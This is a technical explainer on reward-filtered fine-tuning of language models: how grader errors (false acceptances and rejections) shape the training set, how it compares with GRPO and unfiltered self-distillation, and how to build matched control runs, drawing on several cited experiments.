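# Fine-tuning a model on its own graded samples, and what the grader's errors do to the result

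## The training loop and the two ways a grader can be wrong

Reward-filtered fine-tuning trains a generative model, usually a language model, on its own outputs. The model answers each prompt in a set many times, a grader accepts some of the answers, and further training makes the accepted answers more probable. The grader can be a program that compares an answer with a key, a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code does what it should), a reward model (a network trained on human preferences to score answers) or another language model. Much of the literature calls this method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Training on all the samples without grading them is called unfiltered self-imitation.

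The method appeals to developers because they need only problems and a way to check solutions, not written solutions. Its weakness is that the model trains on whatever the grader accepts, so an answer accepted by mistake is treated the same as a good one.

### Sampling and fine-tuning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the answer y,

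p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every possible answer has such a probability, and these probabilities form the model's output distribution for that prompt. Sampling from the model means drawing from this distribution one token at a time, so repeated draws can give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called the temperature controls the spread. The sampling software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one concentrates it on the most likely tokens.

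Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to raise the log-probability of given answers to a set of prompts. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, averaged over the data. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and the same token adds 0.22 once training has raised its probability to 0.8. The formula does not include whether the answer is true or who wrote it, so a developer can replace human solutions with the model's own samples and change nothing else.

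In each round of reward-filtered fine-tuning, the developer samples several answers to each prompt from the current model, runs the grader over them, keeps the accepted ones and fine-tunes on those. The next round samples from the newly trained model. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) expresses the filtering and fine-tuning as a single objective, which is to maximise the average of each sample's log-probability multiplied by its reward of 1 or 0. A sample with reward 0 contributes nothing, just as if it had been deleted.

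### One problem through one round

A training problem might read, "A shop packs pencils in boxes of 12. Mara buys 5 boxes and gives away 17 pencils. How many does she have left?" The answer is 43. The grader could be a short program that compares the model's final answer, character by character, with "43". A sample is correct if it has the right answer and valid working. Eight samples might come out like this.

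| Sample | Working | Final answer | Correct? | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 17 = 43 | 43 | yes | accepts |
| 2 | 12 × 5 = 60; 60 − 17 = 43 | 43 | yes | accepts |
| 3 | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 17 = 53 | 53 | no | rejects |
| 4 | 5 + 12 = 17; 17 − 17 = 0 | 0 | no | rejects |
| 5 | 17 is one box and 5 more; 4 × 12 = 48; 48 − 5 = 43 | 43 | yes | accepts |
| 6 | 5 × 12 = 50; 50 − 7 = 43 | 43 | no | accepts |
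| 7 | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 17 = 43 | forty-three | yes | rejects |
| 8 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 60 | no | rejects |

Samples 1, 2, 5 and 6 go into the training set. In sample 6 two mistakes cancel (50 for 60, and 7 for 17), so fine-tuning will raise the probability of "5 × 12 = 50" as strongly as that of "5 × 12 = 60". Sample 7 is a correct solution, but the model will not train on it because the program cannot read number words. The four rejected samples still become somewhat less probable, but only because probabilities sum to one and the accepted samples take a larger share.

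Whether sample 6 is a grading error depends on what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of grader errors in reinforcement learning, point out that a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a wrong acceptance only if the intended reward covers the reasoning. A developer who cares only about final answers would mark sample 6 correct and see no problem until the bad multiplication appeared elsewhere.

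### History

The loop in this form dates from *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), a 2022 paper by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues. They had the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J write a "rationale" (its working) and an answer for each question. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them and repeated the process until performance levelled off. For questions the model got wrong, they added a second attempt, called rationalization, in which the model saw the right answer and had to justify it. Singh and colleagues later tried rationalization and found that it produced many more solutions like sample 6.

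Three versions followed in the summer of 2023. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) uses the name "Rejection Sampling fine-tuning" for a stage in which the chat model gives K answers to a prompt and the one with the highest reward-model score becomes the training target. This rule accepts one sample per prompt even if all K are poor. Only the largest model did the sampling, and Meta trained the smaller ones on its output, so they were not learning from their own samples. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, shortened the name to RFT and applied the method to grade-school word problems. With 100 samples per question, their 7-billion-parameter model reached 41.7% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when trained on the human solutions alone. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language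 Modeling*, worked on machine translation and called sampling "Grow" and filtered training "Improve". They kept every translation whose reward-model score was above a threshold, which they raised with each Improve step.

Singh and colleagues described their method, ReST-EM, as a case of expectation-maximisation, an older statistical algorithm, and showed that the earlier methods fit the same scheme with different settings. The "rejection sampling" in the other names also comes from statistics. Lambert explains in *Rejection Sampling* that it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding the draws that fail a test, because the distribution one wants is hard to sample directly. The method is still in use. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train models to write small video games, keep the games that launch without an error, and call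 this "rejection-sampling self-distillation".

### Four verdicts and the rates they define

A sample is correct or incorrect, and the grader accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers here are for 100 samples from an imaginary run.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sample | 36 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Incorrect sample | 6 (false positives) | 54 (true negatives) | 60 |
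| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The base accuracy, the share of samples that are correct before filtering, is 40%. The pass rate, the share that the grader accepts, is 42%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct samples that the grader accepts, 36 of 40 or 90%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct samples that it rejects, 4 of 40 or 10%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect samples that it accepts, 6 of 60 or 10%. The precision of the kept set is the share of accepted samples that are correct, 36 of 42 or about 86%.

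Precision is the fraction of samples kept for training that are correct. It is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the fraction of incorrect samples that the grader accepts. This grader accepts one in ten incorrect samples, yet one in seven kept samples is wrong. Precision depends on the base accuracy as well as on the grader, so with the same grader, a larger share of the training set is wrong when the problems are harder.

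Someone running the loop sees only the table's bottom row, 42 accepted and 58 rejected. To fill in the rest, they need trusted labels, which are judgements of individual samples that are reliable enough to check the grader against. When researchers have checked graders this way, the two error rates have often differed widely. Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of competition mathematics problems and accepted no incorrect ones. The samples it kept would all be correct, but about a tenth of the correct samples would be missing.

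### Random and patterned errors

Two graders with the same error rates can still affect a model differently. Suppose a grading service loses one verdict in fifty in transit and records every lost verdict as a rejection. The resulting errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing about a sample except whether it is correct. A time limit on unit tests causes errors that are not random in this sense, because it rejects slow correct programs more often than fast ones.

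Errors of that second type are patterned (Gupta and Joshi say "systematic"). Their simplest example is a checker that compares strings and so rejects "1/2" where the key has "0.5". The kept set then contains decimals and no fractions, and a model trained on it learns to write decimals. This does little harm, but the harm is greater when the grader accepts wrong answers in a pattern. One audit in the survey found a checker that passed answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. This is a blind spot, a kind of mistake that the grader regularly accepts, and a model could start making off-by-one errors on large numbers without having any more answers rejected.

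If a grader accepts wrong answers at random, it lets through the same fraction of every kind, so their relative proportions stay the same. But if its errors follow a pattern, it lets through a larger fraction of one kind, and fine-tuning makes that kind more common among the model's mistakes. The next round of sampling then produces more of it, and the grader accepts it again.

### Dropping a sample and penalising it

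Much of the evidence on grader errors comes from reinforcement learning, which also samples from the model and grades the samples. The distinction between the two methods is partly a matter of naming, and *Llama 2* lists its rejection-sampling stage as a reinforcement learning algorithm. One difference is that reinforcement learning usually draws fresh samples after each small update, whereas the loop here first collects a whole dataset from a fixed model. The two methods can also differ in how they treat rejected samples, which matters more for grading errors.

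GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learning method behind many current reasoning models, weights each sample by its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four of the eight pencil solutions have reward 1 and four have reward 0, so the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The accepted samples get weight +1 and the rejected ones −1. Sample 7, the good solution that ended in "forty-three", would have had weight 0 in reward-filtered fine-tuning, but GRPO trains the model to avoid it. The negative weight comes from subtracting the average. Zelikman and colleagues note that a plain policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 discards the wrong samples, as their filter does. If the grader accepts all eight samples, subtracting the average makes every weight zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt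 under GRPO, while the filtered method trains on all eight.

Zhou and colleagues tested the difference on competitive-programming problems. They ran GRPO with a grader that wrongly rejected a quarter of the correct programs. The trained model's own samples scored 0.608 on the intact tests, compared with 0.696 after training with the intact grader. In filtered fine-tuning, with the size of the training set held fixed, wrong rejections did no measurable harm. The GRPO result concerns behaviour during training, and eight repeated runs were too few to separate wrong rejections from wrong acceptances on held-out problems. Still, the mechanism is clear enough that a reinforcement learning result about wrong rejections should not be applied to filtered fine-tuning without a separate test. Wrong acceptances have more similar effects in the two settings, since both settings raise the probability of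 the bad sample.

### The decisions, in order

Someone about to run the loop has to settle the following.

1. Which prompts to sample on. Lambert calls reusing the prompts of the earlier fine-tuning stage the simplest choice, with some risk of overfitting. A prompt that the model never solves yields nothing to keep, unless the grader makes a mistake.

2. What counts as correct, and which grader will test it. Yuan and colleagues had a program check every calculation as well as the final answer, which would have caught sample 6. This is also the time to collect trusted labels and fill in the verdict table.

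3. How many samples to draw per prompt, and at what temperature. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 10 to 30 as typical; Yuan and colleagues drew 100 at temperature 0.7. A strict grader raises the bill. In the video-game experiment only 73 of 888 first-round samples launched cleanly, about one in twelve. The best temperature also moves as training proceeds, so a setting from the first round may be wrong by the third.

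4. Which of the graded samples to keep. With a yes-or-no grader the developer can keep everything accepted. With scores there is a choice between the best sample for each prompt and the best samples overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the top five overall gives two answers to one prompt and none to another, whose best score was only 0.6.

5. What to do about duplicates and older data. Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model produced 53 correct solutions per question on average, but only about five with distinct equations. They kept one of each and added the original human solutions.

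6. Which weights to train. Gulcehre and colleagues continued from the previous model. Singh and colleagues went back to the base model every round, and found similar results on the target task and much better ones on other tasks.

7. Whether to run another round, and on whose samples. At first Meta trained each version of Llama 2's chat model only on samples from the version before, and the third version got worse at writing rhymes. Meta then brought back the best samples from all earlier versions, which it says cured the problem, though it gives no figures.

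8. What to compare the result with. Lambert recommends a second run, identical except that it picks its samples at random. If the graded run does not beat the random one, the grader or the samples gave no useful signal, and whatever improvement there was came from training on the model's own outputs.

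## First run: training on samples without a filter

Every filtered run needs a control run in which the model trains on its own samples without a filter. The run on randomly picked samples that Lambert recommends is one such control. A developer who compares the filtered model only with the starting model attributes to the grader any change that training would have caused without it. In one experiment below, that comparison more than doubles the filter's apparent benefit, and in another it makes a filter that probably helped look harmful.

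### Why nothing should change on average

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and a single weight sets the balance between them. Under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, training on a sample of A pushes the weight towards A with a strength of 0.3, the probability the model gave B. Training on a sample of B pushes it back with a strength of 0.7. A is sampled more often but its push is weaker, so the average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

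The same cancellation holds for any number of answers and weights. Write ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes that tells how a quantity responds to a small change in each weight. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of log p(y | x), and the average of that gradient over the model's own samples is

Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The first step holds because the gradient of log p is 1/p times the gradient of p, so p cancels. The last step holds because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for a single token, and the same derivation works for whole answers.

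More updates do not help, because the average loss is already as low as it can be. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, and with unlimited samples from the unchanged model, they match from the start. In the example, this minimum is 0.61 per sample.

The terms no longer cancel once a grader removes the rejected answers. The sum Σ ∇p then runs over only the accepted answers, which makes it the gradient of the pass rate, so the first update of a filtered run moves the model towards a higher pass rate.

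In practice, training on unfiltered samples changes models, sometimes a great deal. Real runs differ from the derivation because they use a finite number of samples and because the sampling software usually draws them from a distribution other than the model's own.

### Drift from finite samples

If the model gives A probability 0.7 and B probability 0.3, ten samples might contain eight As and two Bs. Training until the model reproduces those frequencies raises A's probability to 0.8, and the next round samples from the updated model. Nothing pulls the probability back to 0.7, so the errors from successive rounds accumulate in a random walk.

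A convenient measure of variety is the chance that two independent samples differ, which is 2p(1 − p) when A has probability p. Let f be the frequency of A among n samples. Its average is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/n, so the average of f² is p² + p(1 − p)/n. The expected variety after one round is then

2(E[f] − E[f²]) = 2p(1 − p) − 2p(1 − p)/n = 2p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/n).

Each round multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of samples per round. Variety starts here at 0.42. With ten samples per round, its expected value falls to 0.378 after one round and to 0.146 after ten. With a hundred samples per round, ten rounds reduce it about as much as one round does with ten samples.

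The average probability of A across runs stays at 0.7, so drift by itself makes a model neither better nor worse on average. But each run ends up with only one answer, A in 70% of runs and B in the other 30%. Rare answers disappear first, because an answer with probability 0.05 has a 60% chance of being absent from ten samples. Once an answer's frequency reaches zero, it cannot return. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, point out that geneticists know this process as the Wright–Fisher model, in which a finite population with no selection or mutation eventually loses all but one variant of a gene.

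This loss of variety shows up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If A is the correct answer, the starting model has a pass@1 of 70% and a pass@5 of 99.8%. Once the variety is gone, pass@1 averaged over many runs is still 70%, but average pass@5 has fallen to 70%.

A real network shares its weights across thousands of prompts, and training usually stops before it has memorised them, so it does not fit each prompt's frequencies separately. The factor 1 − 1/n therefore describes a limiting case. In the Apple experiment below, pass@5 rose after training on one sample per prompt, although the factor would be zero in that case and leave no variety after the round.

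### Sampling settings that move the target

The zero-gradient result assumes that samples come from the model at temperature 1 with every token allowed. Developers rarely sample that way. They change the temperature and truncate, discarding unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and fine-tuning pulls the model towards the rescaled distribution.

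Take a position with three possible next tokens.

| How the software samples | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation (the model itself) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Temperature 1.6, top-p 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 |

The distributions in the middle two rows are sharper than the model's own, so training on such samples makes the model more confident in what it already preferred, right or wrong. More data does not remove the effect, because it comes from a shift in the target rather than from chance. Repeating the process compounds the effect, since Zhang and colleagues prove that applying two temperatures in succession is the same as applying their product. After three rounds of training on samples drawn at temperature 0.8, each fitted perfectly, the model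 would behave like the original at temperature 0.51.

The last row combines a high temperature with truncation. Truncation removes token C, and the high temperature brings the probabilities of A and B closer together. The strongest result for training without a grader relies on this combination.

### Better code without a grader

Zhang and colleagues at Apple call their method simple self-distillation. They took about 10,000 competitive-programming problems and sampled one solution to each from the model they wanted to improve. They ran no tests on the solutions and removed only empty responses and single-line stubs. Then they fine-tuned the model on the rest and evaluated it on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from February to May 2025.

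All six models scored higher after training. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most, with pass@1 rising from 42.4% to 55.3%. Its pass@5 rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the model had not simply converged on one solution per problem. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 34.0% to 41.5%. The "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, gained less: 3.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter version and 2.1 for the 30-billion one. On 131 problems, 2.1 points is fewer than three problems. The published figures for GPT-OSS-20B cannot all be right. Its overall gain is given as 5.3 points, but that should be an average of its gains on easy (3.3), medium (−0.8) and hard (1.7) problems, so it cannot be higher than all three.

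Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right, but a long tail of wrong ones still holds some probability. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several continuations lead to different workable solutions. A low temperature keeps wrong tokens rare at locks but reduces variety at forks, and a high temperature does the reverse. Truncated sampling at a high temperature leaves almost nothing but the right token at a lock, so training on the samples removes the tail. It leaves several tokens at a fork, and training makes their probabilities more even. The trained model can then run at a higher temperature without choosing wrong tokens at locks.

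If this is right, tuning the temperature alone should not give the original model the same gain. Zhang and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct across a range of temperatures, and its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The trained model beat the best of these scores by 11.8 points. However, they searched for sampling settings on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, so some of the headline gain may come from settings that happen to suit those problems. The same model gained 8.5 points on an older, larger set of 374 problems.

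They also tested whether the samples needed to be any good. They raised the sampling temperature to 2.0 and switched truncation off, which produced near-gibberish. About 62% of the outputs contained no code that a program could extract, yet training on all of the output still raised pass@1 to 48.1%. Correct solutions in the training data can hardly explain that result, and the lock-and-fork theory does not fully explain it either. According to the paper's mathematics, a model fitted perfectly to untruncated samples is the original model at another temperature, and no temperature in the sweep raised the original's pass@1 above 43.5%. Either the right temperature lay outside the sweep or imperfect fitting contributed to the improvement.

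Training improved the smaller models' programming but made them worse at some other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell scripting. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same competition, often because it answered with a block of code and gave no number. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their original scores.

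Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 12.9 points from training on its own unfiltered samples, with no grader. This is the important number for judging a filtered run, because people would have credited the same gain to a grader if one had been used.

### Many rounds without a filter

The Apple experiment ran for one round. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran many rounds to test whether a model's tendencies grow when it trains on its own output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They first fine-tuned a model on a small seed set of texts showing one of seven traits, including flattery of the user, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"). They sampled from this model, fine-tuned the original model on the samples, and repeated the cycle with the newly tuned model.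 Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score at the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

The traits mostly persisted or faded. In experiments on three of the traits, four models wrote free-form documents instead of chat replies, and 12 of 270 runs (about 4%) showed amplification. The chat experiments also produced a few cases, but small changes to the setup eliminated them. The "lucky" trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 samples per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When traits grew, the text usually became incoherent, and one "lucky" model eventually wrote almost nothing except emojis.

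The effect of sample size fits the drift calculation. Large changes in either direction came from runs with a few dozen samples per cycle, while the "bliss" trait held roughly steady with 250 or 1,000 samples, in some runs for 20 cycles. Pure drift should raise a trait as often as it lowers it, but decay was more common here. A likely reason is that each cycle started again from the original model, which lacked the trait, and a few dozen samples may not have been enough to bring the trait back to its previous level.

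Restarting mattered even more when Roe and colleagues switched to direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers, making one more probable and the other less so. They always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the original model's. Traits grew reliably when training continued from the previous weights, but mostly did not when it restarted each cycle. Because this setup has a built-in preference signal, it belongs with filtered training and provides little evidence about unfiltered self-imitation.

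Image models have done much worse. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 on a set of pictures and had it generate one new picture per prompt. They then fine-tuned the original generator on the new pictures, and repeated the process for six iterations. They used four collections, two of drawings and two of photographs. The pictures began to get worse in the third iteration and were unrecognisable two or three iterations later. On the Pokémon drawings, they varied eleven factors, including the learning rate and the wording of the prompts. FID, a statistical distance between the generated and original pictures (lower is better), roughly doubled over the six iterations even when 90% of each training set was real.

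The guidance scale, a sampling setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt, mattered most. Yoon and colleagues compare it to temperature because it trades variety for fidelity. The common value of 7.5 gave good pictures in the first iteration and then oversaturated ones with repeating patterns. A value of 1.0 gave progressively blurrier pictures. Quality declined most slowly at 2.5 for the drawings and 1.5 for the photographs. The team could reproduce the trend at 7.5 by assuming that each iteration kept only the 5% of pictures with the most fine detail, so the sampling setting acted like a grader that favors fine detail.

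These generators also restarted from the original weights each time, so restarting does not always prevent collapse. Yoon and colleagues trained for 100 passes over each set of pictures, which fits the model closely to its samples, and the guidance setting shifted every set in the same direction. Both probably help explain why the pictures collapsed while the traits in text did not.

### The same model with and without the filter

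Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, compared training on filtered and unfiltered samples. They gave Qwen3-4B questions in mathematics, science and programming without answers, and sampled its solutions at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. The same model then checked each solution repeatedly and accepted it only if all the checks agreed. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the first accepted solution to each question and another on unfiltered solutions. The table gives pass@1 in per cent for the strictest filter, with eight samples per question, on tests they had not used to choose settings.

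| Test | Starting model | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filtered minus start | Filtered minus unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 | +10.0 | +7.0 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 | +6.7 | +5.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 | +9.6 | +4.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 | +3.9 | +6.0 |
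| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 | +4.4 | +5.5 |

On GPQA Diamond, the model trained without a filter achieved more than half of the filtered model's gain over the starting model. On the two programming tests, the unfiltered model scored lower than the starting model, so comparing the filtered model with the starting model understates the filter's contribution.

Lee and Liang trained nine filtered versions in each subject, varying the number of samples and checks. In programming, all nine had a higher combined score on the subject's two tests than the unfiltered version, compared with eight in mathematics and only four in science. The filter's benefit is therefore well supported for code, fairly well for mathematics and hardly at all for science, even though the best settings gave good results there.

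The comparison is imperfect because the two models trained on different questions as well as different answers. If the grader accepted no answer to a question, that question is missing from the filtered set but remains in the unfiltered one.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *HARDTESTGEN*. The paper is mainly about generating harder unit tests for programming problems, but they also used the tests to build three training sets. They sampled five solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B, the same model they later fine-tuned, and kept the 4,989 problems for which at least one solution passed the tests and at least one failed. For each problem, the "good" set took a passing solution, the "bad" set a failing one and the "random" set any one of the five, so all three sets had the same problems and the same size. They evaluated the fine-tuned models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench.

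| Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained on the bad set | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Trained on the random set | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Trained on the good set | 36.00% | 60.00% |

The filtered run scored 2.5 points lower on pass@1 than the starting model, but 3.25 points higher than the run trained on the random set, and it also beat that run on pass@10. Something about the fine-tuning hurt single-attempt accuracy in every version, and the filter recovered part of the loss. A developer who saw only the first and last rows might have blamed the tests and looked for a better grader, when the training recipe needed fixing.

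The random set came last on pass@1, 1.25 points (about one problem) below the bad set, although it should have scored between the good and bad sets because it mixes passing and failing solutions. Differences of that size are probably noise in this experiment, and the good set's 3.25-point advantage is not much larger.

### Why two unfiltered runs on code disagree

Training on unfiltered samples improved programming performance in the Apple experiment and slightly worsened it in Lee and Liang's. The closest comparison is between Apple's Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which gained 3.3 points on LiveCodeBench v6, and Lee and Liang's Qwen3-4B, which lost 1.1. The gap to explain is four or five points, much smaller than the gap between the headline results.

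The sampling settings are the most obvious possible explanation. Apple sampled from Qwen3-4B-Thinking at temperature 1.1 and from the Qwen instruct models at 1.6, with truncation to the 20 most likely tokens. Lee and Liang used 0.8, which sharpens the target at every token, including forks. But a low temperature cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also used 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, with tighter truncation, and that model still gained 3.5 points.

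Training also differed. Lee and Liang's recipe for this model ran up to 4,000 updates of 64 samples, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, on solutions to about 9,000 programming questions. Apple trained its thinking models for 300 updates of 32 samples, roughly one pass over the data, at a quarter of that learning rate. Training longer and at a higher learning rate on a fixed set fits a model more closely to the chance features of that set, as in the drift example. Apple's instruct models are another partial counterexample, since they had 2,500 updates and gained the most.

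The effects of the remaining differences are harder to judge. Apple used later releases of the Qwen3 models. Its prompts were all competition problems, while Lee and Liang's included "code golf", where the aim is to write the shortest program. Lee and Liang capped solutions at 32,768 tokens and dropped incomplete ones, so even their unfiltered set lacked some of the longest attempts. Apple allowed four times that length. Apple evaluated its trained and untrained models at different temperatures. Lee and Liang picked the best checkpoint of each run using a separate set of problems. The two LiveCodeBench v6 sets cover overlapping but different months.

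Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time. The most informative experiment would repeat Lee and Liang's unfiltered run with Apple's sampling settings and change nothing else. Until someone runs it, a developer cannot predict from the literature whether unfiltered training will help or hurt a given model, and has to try it on that model.

### Building a matched control

A fair control differs from the filtered run only in how it picks its samples. Suppose a developer draws eight samples for each of 1,000 prompts, and the grader accepts at least one sample for 600 of the prompts. The filtered set contains one accepted sample for each of the 600. The control uses the same 600 prompts but picks one of the eight samples for each at random, whether or not the grader accepted it. Both sets come from the same draw, so their sampling settings match.

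This control removes the effect of losing 400 prompts, which are probably the hardest. To measure that effect, a second control can use 600 of the 1,000 prompts, chosen at random, with one random sample for each. The difference between the two controls' results is the effect of the choice of prompts.

Both runs should start from the same weights and use the same learning rate, batch size and number of updates. Long solutions fail more often on some tasks, so the accepted samples may be shorter, and the control would then train on more tokens per update even with the same number of samples. The developer should at least record the token counts and, if they are far apart, pick random samples for the control that are similar in length to the accepted ones. Any rule that removes empty or unfinished answers must apply to both sets. If training takes several rounds, the control run should generate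 each round's samples with its own latest model, never with the filtered run's model.

The control's random samples include some that the grader accepted. The control and the kept set differ a great deal when the base accuracy is 40% and the kept set is 86% correct, but they are nearly the same when those figures are 90% and 98%. In the second case, we could learn little about the grader from equal scores.

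Training can change the temperature at which a model performs best, so the developer should try several temperatures for the filtered model, the control and the starting model. The developer should then choose the best temperature for each on one set of problems and report scores on another. Recording pass@5 or pass@10 alongside pass@1 helps, because a loss of variety appears there first. Each version also needs more than one training run, with different random seeds. Without repeats, the developer couldn't tell whether the filter or luck caused a gap like the 3.25 points between He and colleagues' good and random sets.

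## Choosing the acceptance rule and calculating what it lets through

A matched control run measures the filter's contribution after training. Before training, a developer can calculate how much of the training set will be correct from the grader's two error rates, the model's base accuracy, and the rule for choosing among the graded samples. In an example below, the same grader and prompts give a training set that is 74% or 60% correct, depending on how many samples each prompt supplies.

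### What a filter does to the distribution

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the model's probability of answer y and a(y) the probability that the grader accepts it. A program that always returns the same verdict has a(y) equal to 1 or 0, while a language model that grades with some randomness can have values in between. The chance of drawing y and then keeping it is p(y) × a(y). Dividing by the total over all answers gives the distribution of the kept samples:

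q(y) = p(y) a(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) a(y).

Z is the pass rate on that prompt. Under a fixed yes/no rule, every rejected answer drops to probability zero and every accepted answer becomes 1/Z times as likely. At the 42% pass rate of the imaginary run in the first section, that factor is 2.4. Accepted answers keep their proportions to one another, so an accepted solution the model writes ten times as often as another will also appear ten times as often in the kept set.

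The usual measure of how far q has moved from p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over samples from q. Under a yes/no rule, q(y)/p(y) is 1/Z for every kept answer, so the divergence is log(1/Z), using natural logarithms. A pass rate of 42% gives 0.87, and a pass rate of one in twelve, as in the video-game experiment, gives 2.5. A grader that decides partly at random moves the distribution less for the same pass rate. If it accepted every answer with probability 0.42, q would equal p and the divergence would be zero.

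*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same filter when it is used to answer questions, with the model drawing answers until the grader accepts one. This takes 1/Z draws on average, so the divergence is the logarithm of that average.

They also prove a link with reinforcement learning. A common version maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Its best solution multiplies each p(y) by e^(r/β), where r is the reward. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a pass rate of 42%, accepted answers make up 84% of that solution at β = 0.5 and over 99.99% at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the solution becomes q. Filtered fine-tuning and lightly regularised reinforcement learning therefore have the same target, although neither is sure to reach it.

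### The first update is a policy gradient

Fine-tuning on the kept samples follows the average of ∇log p(y) over q. At the start of training, when the model is still the one that produced the samples, this average is

Σ q(y) ∇log p(y) = (1/Z) Σ p(y) a(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇Z / Z = ∇log Z.

The middle sum is a policy gradient, the basic reinforcement learning update, which averages the reward times ∇log p(y) over the model's samples. The reward is 1 for an accepted sample and 0 for a rejected one. Unlike GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward, this update has no baseline. A constant baseline would change the update in a finite batch but not on average, because ∇log p(y) averages to zero over the model's unfiltered samples.

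The two methods differ after the first update because the filtered run's target stays fixed at q. If the model gave two accepted answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, q gives them 0.75 and 0.25, and a model that fits q perfectly stops changing there. In a policy gradient run, the three-to-one ratio between the two answers can change.

### Threshold, best of n or quota

A score threshold keeps every sample whose score reaches a cut-off, and a yes/no grader similarly keeps every sample that passes. Under either rule, easy prompts fill most of the training set because more of their samples pass. Best-of-n selection, which Meta used for Llama 2, keeps the highest-scoring of n samples for each prompt. A quota keeps the same number of accepted samples for every prompt, which means drawing more samples where the pass rate is low.

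Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the scores. Let F(y) be the probability that a random sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n selects y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. With n = 16, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores 15% of the time and from the bottom half about once in 65,000 prompts.

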